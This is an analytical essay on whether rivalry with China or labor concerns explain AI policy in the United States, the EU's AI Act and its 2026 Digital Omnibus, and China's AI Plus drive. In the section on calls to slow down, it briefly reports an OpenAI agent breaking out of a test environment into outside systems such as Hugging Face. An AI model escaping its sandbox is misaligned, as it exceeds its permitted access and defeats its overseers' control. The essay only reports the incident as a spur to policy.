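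Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again in December, hoping to add preemption to the annual defense bill, where an argument about China should work best. Congress passed the bill without it, but included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depended largely on the courts. Competitiveness concerns could explain the order, but so could lobbying by developers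 and Trump's dislike of regulation.

The order also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules, but not those on child safety. Child safety rules can slow a company down as much as any others, so the exemption makes more sense as a response to the objections that had defeated the ban in July than as part of a plan to beat China. Later that month, despite the threat of lawsuits, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI similar to California's.

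In March 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations that would have let states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children but barred them from regulating how companies develop AI. The previous Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills and passed none, according to Brennan Center for Justice figures cited in Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, so the recommendations were unlikely to become law whatever China did.

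In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. It would have created federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft also included a voluntary federal testing program and required disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet, but thought its sweeping preemption did more harm than the rest did good.

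Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents under a single national standard. Obernolte said it would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future also praised the bill for preserving American leadership. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had warned that safety rules would hand that leadership to China.

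### Early access and export controls

The White House became more interested in safety in the spring of 2026. For months, officials had dismissed worries about AI and national security and had mainly tried to preempt state laws. Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. On June 2, Trump signed an order on voluntary early access to frontier models, but it created no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

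Ten days later the Commerce Department found such a power in export controls, which it used to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats this as licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues also think the administration already operates something close to a licensing regime.

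In May Trump worried that a voluntary 90-day review would cause America to lose its lead. In June his administration took an American company's best models off the market for almost three weeks. A government worried about losing even a few weeks to rivals probably would not have done this unless it feared that foreigners would get hold of the models, which export controls are supposed to prevent. So rivalry can explain both the withdrawal and the canceled signing in May.

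Mythos accounts for the timing of the policy better than anything China did, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to withdraw its models while OpenAI only had to limit a release. Trump's allies already disliked Anthropic, which may have made it an easier target. Basu (2026) calls its chief executive a "MAGA bogeyman" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, so the evidence can't settle why the two companies were treated differently. Jobs played no visible part in the policy.

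### Calls to slow down

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing models before deployment the day OpenAI took responsibility. He must have drafted it earlier, and Obernolte and Trahan had been working on theirs since at least June, so the incident can't have started the push for federal rules. It did give supporters a vivid example. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited that summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory standards and for states to keep the right to go further.

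Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on September 12, and Musk and Altman agreed. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Altman also said OpenAI had discussed pausing tests to make its technology safer.

Trump and the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, both responded to Amodei's essay the next day by citing China. Johnson warned that China "will overlap us" if Congress imposed a moratorium, and that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race. Amodei had asked for international cooperation as well as unilateral steps, so Johnson was responding to a cruder proposal than Amodei's. Johnson did say that companies should take the lead in making AI safer.

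Johnson feared that China would overtake America, while Trump said on September 26 that "we're leading China by a lot," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Yet both refused to slow down. If that policy is right whatever the size of America's lead, then the size of the lead can't be what decides it. Trump might simply want the largest lead possible, but that would make the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June hard to explain.

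In September David Sacks replied that Amodei and Altman should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. If three leading companies slowed down by choice, America would lose at least as much of its lead as it would from a 30-day review. In May Sacks had objected to a voluntary review partly because it might become compulsory. His reply suggests that he minded government control more than delay, though he may have said it because he doubted that the companies would slow down.

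Other Republicans wanted both safeguards and to beat China in AI. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who campaigns against the rapid expansion of data centers, asked for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*). Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a law to shut down rogue models, and Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these three proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared committees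 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Trump settled on a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that promised "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding." Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Sacks treated it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. Safety incidents explain why Trump needed to respond that month, but the competitiveness argument and his dislike of regulation can both explain why the accord had no legal force. He also turned down joint efforts with China, whose leader, Xi Jinping, had just urged safeguards in Washington.

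### The midterms

Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main opponent, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

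The two networks fought hardest over a June Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained very little from Bores's defeat.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Republican Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," despite more than $4 million from the industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in Colorado, Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe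 Evans, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel.

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centers with shaping several important races. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so AI probably wasn't the main cause. Local ballot measures are better evidence because voters decided on the projects directly. They rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures. Companies can argue that America needs data centers to beat China, but residents still have to live near them.

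### Three bills in December

By December 4 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | No binding federal safety standards; independent organizations do the evaluations |
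| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Such limits are close to what Amodei asked for in September and the opposite of what the race argument supports. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

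None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set one national standard. Democrats probably accepted preemption to win Republican support, and no longer need to because they expect to control both chambers in January. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The election explains the change much better than anything China did between July and December.

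A Republican president can still veto any of these bills, and in November Trump again rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the White House's "SI Force," named after Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence," also gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Rivalry against the other explanations

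| Decision | Competitiveness explanation predicts | Labor explanation predicts | What happened | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Restrict sales to China | Nothing clear | Restricted | Hardly, though rivalry beats business lobbying |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Veto | Sign | Vetoed | Hardly, since lobbying also predicts a veto |
| SB 53, 2025 | Veto, especially after DeepSeek | Sign | Signed | Somewhat, against competitiveness |
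| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Pass | Reject | Rejected 99 to 1 | Well, against competitiveness, though states' rights did more than labor |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Issue | Refuse | Issued, with a proposed exemption for child safety | Somewhat, for competitiveness |
| Early access and export controls, June 2026 | Leave American developers alone, or keep their models from foreigners | Nothing clear | Voluntary review, then a forced withdrawal | Hardly |
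| Federal safety bills, 2026 | No law | A law that also protects jobs | No law by December 4 | Hardly |

The labor explanation makes weaker predictions about these rules than about ports and trucks, because few jobs depend on a developer's safety plan. The main explanations other than rivalry are lobbying, safety scares and the states' defense of their own powers.

Lobbying is also only a partial explanation, because the developers disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the order that Trump canceled in May, but Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have since funded opposing sides in elections. The competitiveness argument may matter most when developers disagree, because it gives a president who dislikes regulation a reason to prefer one group of companies over another.

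Congress passes very few AI laws of any kind, so its failure to regulate frontier AI is weak evidence that the China argument works. The same inertia has protected state rules. If most members had believed those rules would make America lose the race, they could have overridden them in the tax bill, in the defense bill or through Obernolte and Trahan's compromise.

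## The European Union's AI Act and the move to loosen it

In Washington, officials and companies have mostly used competitiveness to argue against AI safety rules, but in Brussels it first helped to justify them. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, presented the AI Act in 2021 as a way to build a strong European AI market. In November 2025 it proposed delaying and trimming the Act, again to help European companies compete. Europe's main rivals were American and Chinese companies both times, so rivalry alone can't explain the reversal.

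### Rules as a competitive strategy

The Commission worried about Europe falling behind in AI well before it wrote the Act. Its 2018 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe, against €6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. Europe could not easily match that spending, but it had about 450 million consumers, and foreign companies often followed its product rules, an example of the California effect. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission argued that people and companies would buy more AI if the law made it trustworthy, and that one European law would spare companies from dealing with 27 national ones.

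The proposal of April 21, 2021 sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices, such as government social scoring, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending and policing, or AI that keeps a product like a medical device safe. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and show before sale that the system complies. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who presented the plan, called trust "a must, not a nice to have" and said the EU was leading the development of global norms. The Commission still says on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally."

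The Commission based the proposal on Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which allows laws that make the single market work. This is weak evidence of an economic motive, because the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights and its lawyers would probably have cited the single market in any case. Regine Paul gives a stronger reason to take that motive seriously in *European Artificial Intelligence "Trusted Throughout the World"* (2023), where she argues that the Commission used the language of risk to create a competitive common market for AI.

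In *The Politics of Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance Reform in the European Union* (2022), Ronit Justo-Hanani concluded that global economic competition, the EU's institutions and the preferences of domestic groups all shaped the policy, at different stages. Her main method was process tracing, which follows a decision from stage to stage and checks for the evidence each explanation predicts. Some evidence is necessary for an explanation to hold. For example, American pressure can only have caused a decision if it came first. Other evidence, such as a minister's private note admitting to the motive, would be hard to explain in any other way. This approach also suits the later reversal, because the Commission, the national governments and the Parliament each had a chance to change the outcome.

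Unions thought the proposal did too little for workers. Aída Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute called in 2021 for a separate directive on AI in employment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) formally demanded one in December 2022. The Act treats a hiring program as a product whose maker can usually check its own compliance, whereas labor law can give workers a say in whether and how their employer uses it. BusinessEurope, the main employers' confederation, accepted a risk-based law but wanted narrower definitions of AI and of high risk.

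Unions got some of what they wanted in the final Act. It bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Member states may also pass laws that protect workers better.

### The fight over foundation models

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the debate, because the proposal had said little about general-purpose models. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to regulate foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many uses. More than 150 executives from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens responded with a letter warning that the rules would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

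In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing "un-tested norms" for these models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both promising developers, lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. DigitalEurope, a technology industry group, and 32 national associations also asked for lighter rules that month. Organizations of authors and performers, including unions, wanted binding transparency rules on the works that developers use for training.

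The three governments mostly lost. Under the deal of December 8, 2023, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure it. Codes survived in the form of a code of practice, which developers can use to show that they meet these legal obligations.

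France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the Act in the Council, where national governments vote. Blocking a law there takes at least four countries with over 35 percent of the EU's population, and these three had about 47 percent. President Emmanuel Macron complained days after the deal that "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent." Yet on February 2, 2024 all 27 governments backed the text. Blocking it could have killed the whole Act shortly before the European elections in June, and the three governments may have wanted to avoid that even if they cared about Mistral. Their competitiveness argument helped them win concessions, such as lighter duties for many open-source models, but not the exemption they wanted.

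The Parliament approved the Act on March 13, 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August. Its obligations were to start in stages.

### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* at the European Commission's request. He wrote that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European and that Europe needed another €750 to 800 billion of investment a year. He also blamed regulation, counting around 100 EU technology laws. The European Trade Union Confederation welcomed the call for investment but opposed deregulation.

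The Commission quickly took up the report's language but did not move to delay the Act. In February 2025 it dropped a proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the aim of dropping the proposal was competitiveness and denied that the Commission was giving in to Washington. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 was mainly adoption policy. In it, the Commission promised up to five "gigafactories," computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a tripling of Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years. It also offered companies a help desk for the AI Act and asked them which rules were causing uncertainty.

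On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson answered the next day that there would be no "stop the clock." In September, Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and in November, France and Germany asked for a one-year delay. A group of 127 civil society organizations and unions urged the Commission to leave existing protections alone.

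On November 19 the Commission published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, and a separate proposal on data protection and other digital rules. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The Commission proposed a pause of up to 16 months, four and a half months after it had refused any pause.

### What changed in 2026

The Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council followed on June 29 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

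The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists them alongside the dates that did not change.

| Obligation | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
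| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | August 2, 2027, under the AI Act | August 2, 2028, under the EU's machinery law |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| At least one national test program for AI, known as a regulatory sandbox | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
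| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | No change |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The omnibus also changed some of the Act's duties. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The omnibus extended the Act's simplified paperwork for small companies to somewhat larger ones. It also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that only improves performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger people.

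Machinery was the biggest loss for unions. The Act's high-risk rules would have covered a forklift's AI braking system, for example. Instead, the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani of the ETUC argue that nobody yet knows how completely the protections will carry over. They attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, which cited competitiveness. The omnibus requires the new rules to give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's, so the unions worry about how the Commission will use its discretion and about the one-year delay.

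Other critics thought the omnibus did too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since they mostly gave Brussels more time. That description is less fair for machinery than for hiring tools, whose main requirements will be nearly the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026.

The new ban tightened the Act while the EU was trying to simplify it. The Commission's proposal had not included a ban. Lawmakers added it during the negotiations, after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualized images of women and children on a large scale around the start of 2026. This fits the explanation that scandals and scares drive safety policy.

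### Why did the Commission change its mind?

The reason given in the law for the delay is that technical standards were late. These standards translate broad requirements, such as accuracy or human oversight, into specific procedures, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows them. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Without a delay, the high-risk rules would have started with no finished standards, and many countries had also not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

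The timing fits this explanation well, since the second missed deadline fell between the Commission's refusal in July and its proposal in November, but the terms of the delay fit it less well. The Commission had suggested starting the high-risk rules soon after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and the Council fixed the start at those dates, so companies will have until then even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates also have an advantage unrelated to loosening the rules, because companies can plan for them and the Commission cannot postpone them on its own.

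Late standards also can't explain why the final law moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission's proposal didn't include that change. Its title mentions the AI Act and the aviation safety law, and the final title adds the machinery law.

American pressure came before the proposal, so it could have influenced the omnibus, but the final provisions suggest that Washington was not driving it. Besides Vance's speech, the US mission to the EU had objected in April 2025 to the code of practice for general-purpose models, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he disliked. If this pressure had been driving the omnibus, the rules on general-purpose models should have been the first to be cut, since they fall mainly on American developers. They stayed, and fines became possible on schedule in August 2026. The omnibus even strengthened the AI Office,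 the Commission unit that supervises these models, by extending its exclusive authority to AI systems built by companies in the same group as the model's developer. It also made the Commission the supervisor of AI inside the largest online platforms, most of which are American.

American companies gained from the delay to the high-risk rules and from the four extra months to mark AI-generated content. They could gain much more from the data protection omnibus, which would make it easier to train AI on personal data. American pressure may explain the omnibus better than it explains the AI Act changes, but the Parliament and the Council had not adopted the proposal by late November.

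The European Parliament moved to the right in the June 2024 election. The center-right European People's Party and the three groups further right started the term with 375 of 720 seats, enough for a majority without the center-left or the liberals. They used that majority in November 2025, when the Parliament voted 382 to 249 to cut companies' sustainability reporting duties. The AI omnibus didn't depend on it. The omnibus passed with 423 votes in favor and 231 against or abstaining, so at least 48 of the votes in favor must have come from outside those four groups. The election may have mattered earlier, by making the Commission confident that it could reopen a law barely a year old.

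The remaining explanation, competitiveness, predicts relief for European companies in particular. The omnibus gave relief to smaller firms and to makers of machinery, one of Europe's strongest export industries. It left the duties of the big American model developers in place. This pattern is the best evidence that the competitiveness argument shaped the content of the law. Industry lobbying would have produced much the same pattern, though, and Ståhl and Romani's account includes both. The word "competitiveness" appears in only one of the law's 47 recitals, the paragraphs that give its reasons, and that recital concerns standards for companies that must follow several laws at once. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the legal reasons for a law often differ from the political motives behind it.

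*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, names the Draghi report, Trump's return and DeepSeek's success as the events that led the EU, the United States and China to reposition themselves. The project's supporters include Amazon and Microsoft. The three events happened within about five months, so their effects are hard to separate.

The Commission's original strategy became less plausible between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 the Commission could hope that other countries would copy the AI Act, as many had copied the EU's data protection law, which would have given European companies a head start in complying. By 2025 Trump had repealed Biden's guardrails and was attacking European ones, so European companies seemed more likely to bear costs that their rivals would avoid. The Commission probably still wanted a larger European AI industry but had become less confident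 that strict rules would help create one.

If so, competitiveness did influence the reversal. But as with American chip exports, a forecaster could not have predicted the policy from that goal alone, and would also have needed to know whether officials expected others to follow Europe's rules.

### Platform workers and algorithmic bosses

The EU's law on app-based work is a useful contrast because it mainly concerned worker protection. In December 2021 the Commission proposed a directive, which each member state must write into its own law, for people who deliver food or drive passengers through apps. It estimated that 28 million people in the EU worked through such platforms and that up to 5.5 million of them might be wrongly classified as self-employed. The proposal would have presumed that someone was an employee if the platform met two of five criteria for control, such as setting their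 pay.

Unions strongly supported this. Employers' groups opposed a presumption for the whole EU, and Uber warned that it might have to leave hundreds of cities and raise prices by as much as 40 percent. Governments rejected two compromises, in December 2023 and February 2024. In March 2024 Estonia, the home of the ride-hailing company Bolt, and Greece changed their positions. The directive then passed without the support of France or Germany, two of the three governments that had tried to spare foundation models a few months earlier.

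The final Platform Work Directive lets each country design its own presumption of employment, a major concession. The rules on algorithms were weakened much less. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and a person must decide whether to suspend or close an account. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers also have a right to information about automated systems and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

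Competitiveness was a weak argument against the directive, because a Chinese or American company needs couriers in Lyon to deliver dinner there, and every platform in a country must follow the same rules, wherever its headquarters are. Uber's threat to leave was credible only for cities where it would have lost money, and a competitor could have replaced it.

The harder test for labor is whether the EU will extend these protections to ordinary workplaces. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) explain that the directive covers only platform work and that the AI Act doesn't cover scheduling or monitoring software outside its definition of AI. They add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42 percent of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies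 in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management.

In December 2025 the Parliament voted 451 to 45 to ask the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. Because the same right-leaning Parliament approved the omnibus six months later, this vote is another reason to doubt that the 2024 election alone explains the move to loosen the AI Act. The Commission's reply was vague. Agence Europe reports that it promised a legislative act after consulting unions and employers, but also said that EU action should "support and enable the take-up of AI at work."

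The Commission had already begun consulting both sides that month on a broader Quality Jobs Act. BusinessEurope (2026) opened its reply by claiming that "quality jobs are a result of competitiveness," which implies that new obligations could reduce the number of good jobs. The ETUC (2026) asked for binding laws, including one on algorithmic management and AI at work. industriAll Europe, which represents 7 million workers in manufacturing, mining and energy, called good jobs the backbone of a resilient economy and said Europe had pursued competitiveness in the wrong way. Both sides accept competitiveness as a goal but disagree about whether worker protection serves it.

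A little evidence supports the unions' view. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers about new technology improved the quality of their jobs without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to settle the question, and firms that agree to take part may have unusually good relations with their staff.

In July 2026 the Commission opened a second round of consultation on the Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management as one of five areas (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The ETUC objected that the Commission was still considering non-binding measures. Pape (2026) noted in *Towards a quality jobs act* that the Commission might not propose new measures in every area. At the end of November, Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, still hoped to adopt the proposal in early December,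 with a chapter on algorithmic management. The Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on it, and reaching agreement on platform work took them almost three years.

Meanwhile the omnibus on data protection could take away a tool that workers already have. Uber drivers have used their right to see the data a company holds on them to defend their rights at work. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposed changes would weaken data protection for all workers in the EU. The Commission published the proposals without a full impact assessment.

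### Where competitiveness and labor predicted different outcomes

| Decision | Competitiveness explanation predicts | Labor explanation predicts | What happened | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposal, 2021 | Strict or light rules, depending on whether officials expect others to copy them | A law that gives workers a say | Strict product rules that cover hiring and management software | Hardly |
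| Foundation models, 2023 | Exempt them | Nothing clear, apart from creative workers | Binding rules with concessions | Somewhat, against competitiveness |
| Platform Work Directive, 2024 | Reject or weaken it | Adopt it | Adopted, with a weaker presumption of employment | Somewhat, for labor |
| Digital Omnibus on AI, 2026 | Loosen rules for European companies | Keep workplace protections on schedule | Hiring rules 16 months late, machinery moved out | Somewhat, for competitiveness |
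| Law on algorithmic management | Refuse, or keep it voluntary | Propose a binding law | Commission still preparing it at the end of November 2026 | Not yet |

The omnibus is the clearest European loss for labor, because unions opposed the delay and got almost nothing in return. But the missing standards gave the Commission a reason to delay that was unrelated to rivals or unions. If the standards had been ready in 2025, the Commission would probably still have proposed simpler paperwork, but it would have struggled to defend 16 more months without the rules on hiring.

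Unions did better on platform work, which companies could not move abroad, than on AI products that compete in a world market. This matches the American pattern with ports and trucks, but the sample is small. The platform work directive also had the advantage that its supporters could describe specific people, such as a courier whose account an algorithm had closed, while few workers knew that the AI Act would have protected them from a faulty hiring program.

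## China's AI adoption drive and its workers

American and European officials often name China as the country they must not fall behind. China's leaders worry about falling behind the United States, and they face no independent unions, opposition parties or competitive elections, so the competitiveness argument would be most likely to drive policy there. China's government has pushed AI into its economy unusually quickly, but it also wrote binding rules for chatbots while its companies were behind. In 2026 it asked officials to be careful with AI in industries that employ many people.

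### What AI Plus is for

China's main AI adoption policy is the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It wants China to have a fully "intelligent" economy by 2035.

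The State Council did not define the penetration rate, so a factory with one chatbot might count the same as one that has rebuilt its production line, and it will be hard to tell whether China meets the targets. IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* describes the percentages as targets for key sectors, which is a different measure. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that AI adoption in key industries has already passed 80 percent, also without defining adoption.

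The government's tools include investment funds, public procurement, shared datasets, cheap computing power and national bases where companies can try out applications. The State Council also wants rules that tolerate failed experiments, and it encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source software. A separate plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark companies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the initiative, but local governments do much of the work. In *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment warns that many local governments are short of cash and may waste money by copying one another.

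The State Council gives mostly domestic reasons for AI Plus. It expects AI to become a major source of growth, wants it used in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and names no rival country. In its 2017 AI plan, by contrast, it called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said the leading developed countries were treating AI as a matter of national strength and security.

Rivalry remained part of official thinking between the two documents. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, sets national priorities until 2030. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government describes rivalry between major countries as more intense than ever and wants to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications." It also mentions weak demand, pressure on jobs and a changing population. Singer lists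 the property crisis, ageing and low consumer confidence among the problems AI is supposed to ease.

A government with those problems would probably want AI in its factories and hospitals even if the United States had no AI industry, so AI Plus is weaker evidence for the competitiveness explanation than its scale suggests. The State Council's failure to mention rivals in 2025 isn't strong evidence against that explanation either, because it was instructing officials, who don't need persuading, whereas American politicians cite China partly to persuade voters and legislators.

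Chip policy is better evidence of rivalry. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises an independent system of Chinese hardware and software, and regulators have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips even though Chinese ones are worse. Fear of being cut off by Washington can explain this, but the pursuit of growth alone can't, because using worse chips slows the adoption that AI Plus is meant to speed up. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out, however, that China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades, so American export controls can't be the only cause. In both countries, chip policy is the clearest case of rivalry leading the government to accept drawbacks.

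### Is Beijing racing to general AI?

Many Americans who cite China assume that its government is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The best public evidence for this is one phrase in the Five-Year Plan about "exploring pathways towards general AI." Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The consultancy thinks the word "exploring" shows that Beijing either doubts that current methods are the only route or is reluctant to build a strategy around a disputed concept.

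Translators also disagree about the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* argues that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and doesn't imply surpassing people. Another replies that a five-year plan matters more than the earlier documents because it usually affects which officials get promoted. Both points can be right, since officials may be promoted for work on general-purpose AI rather than AGI.

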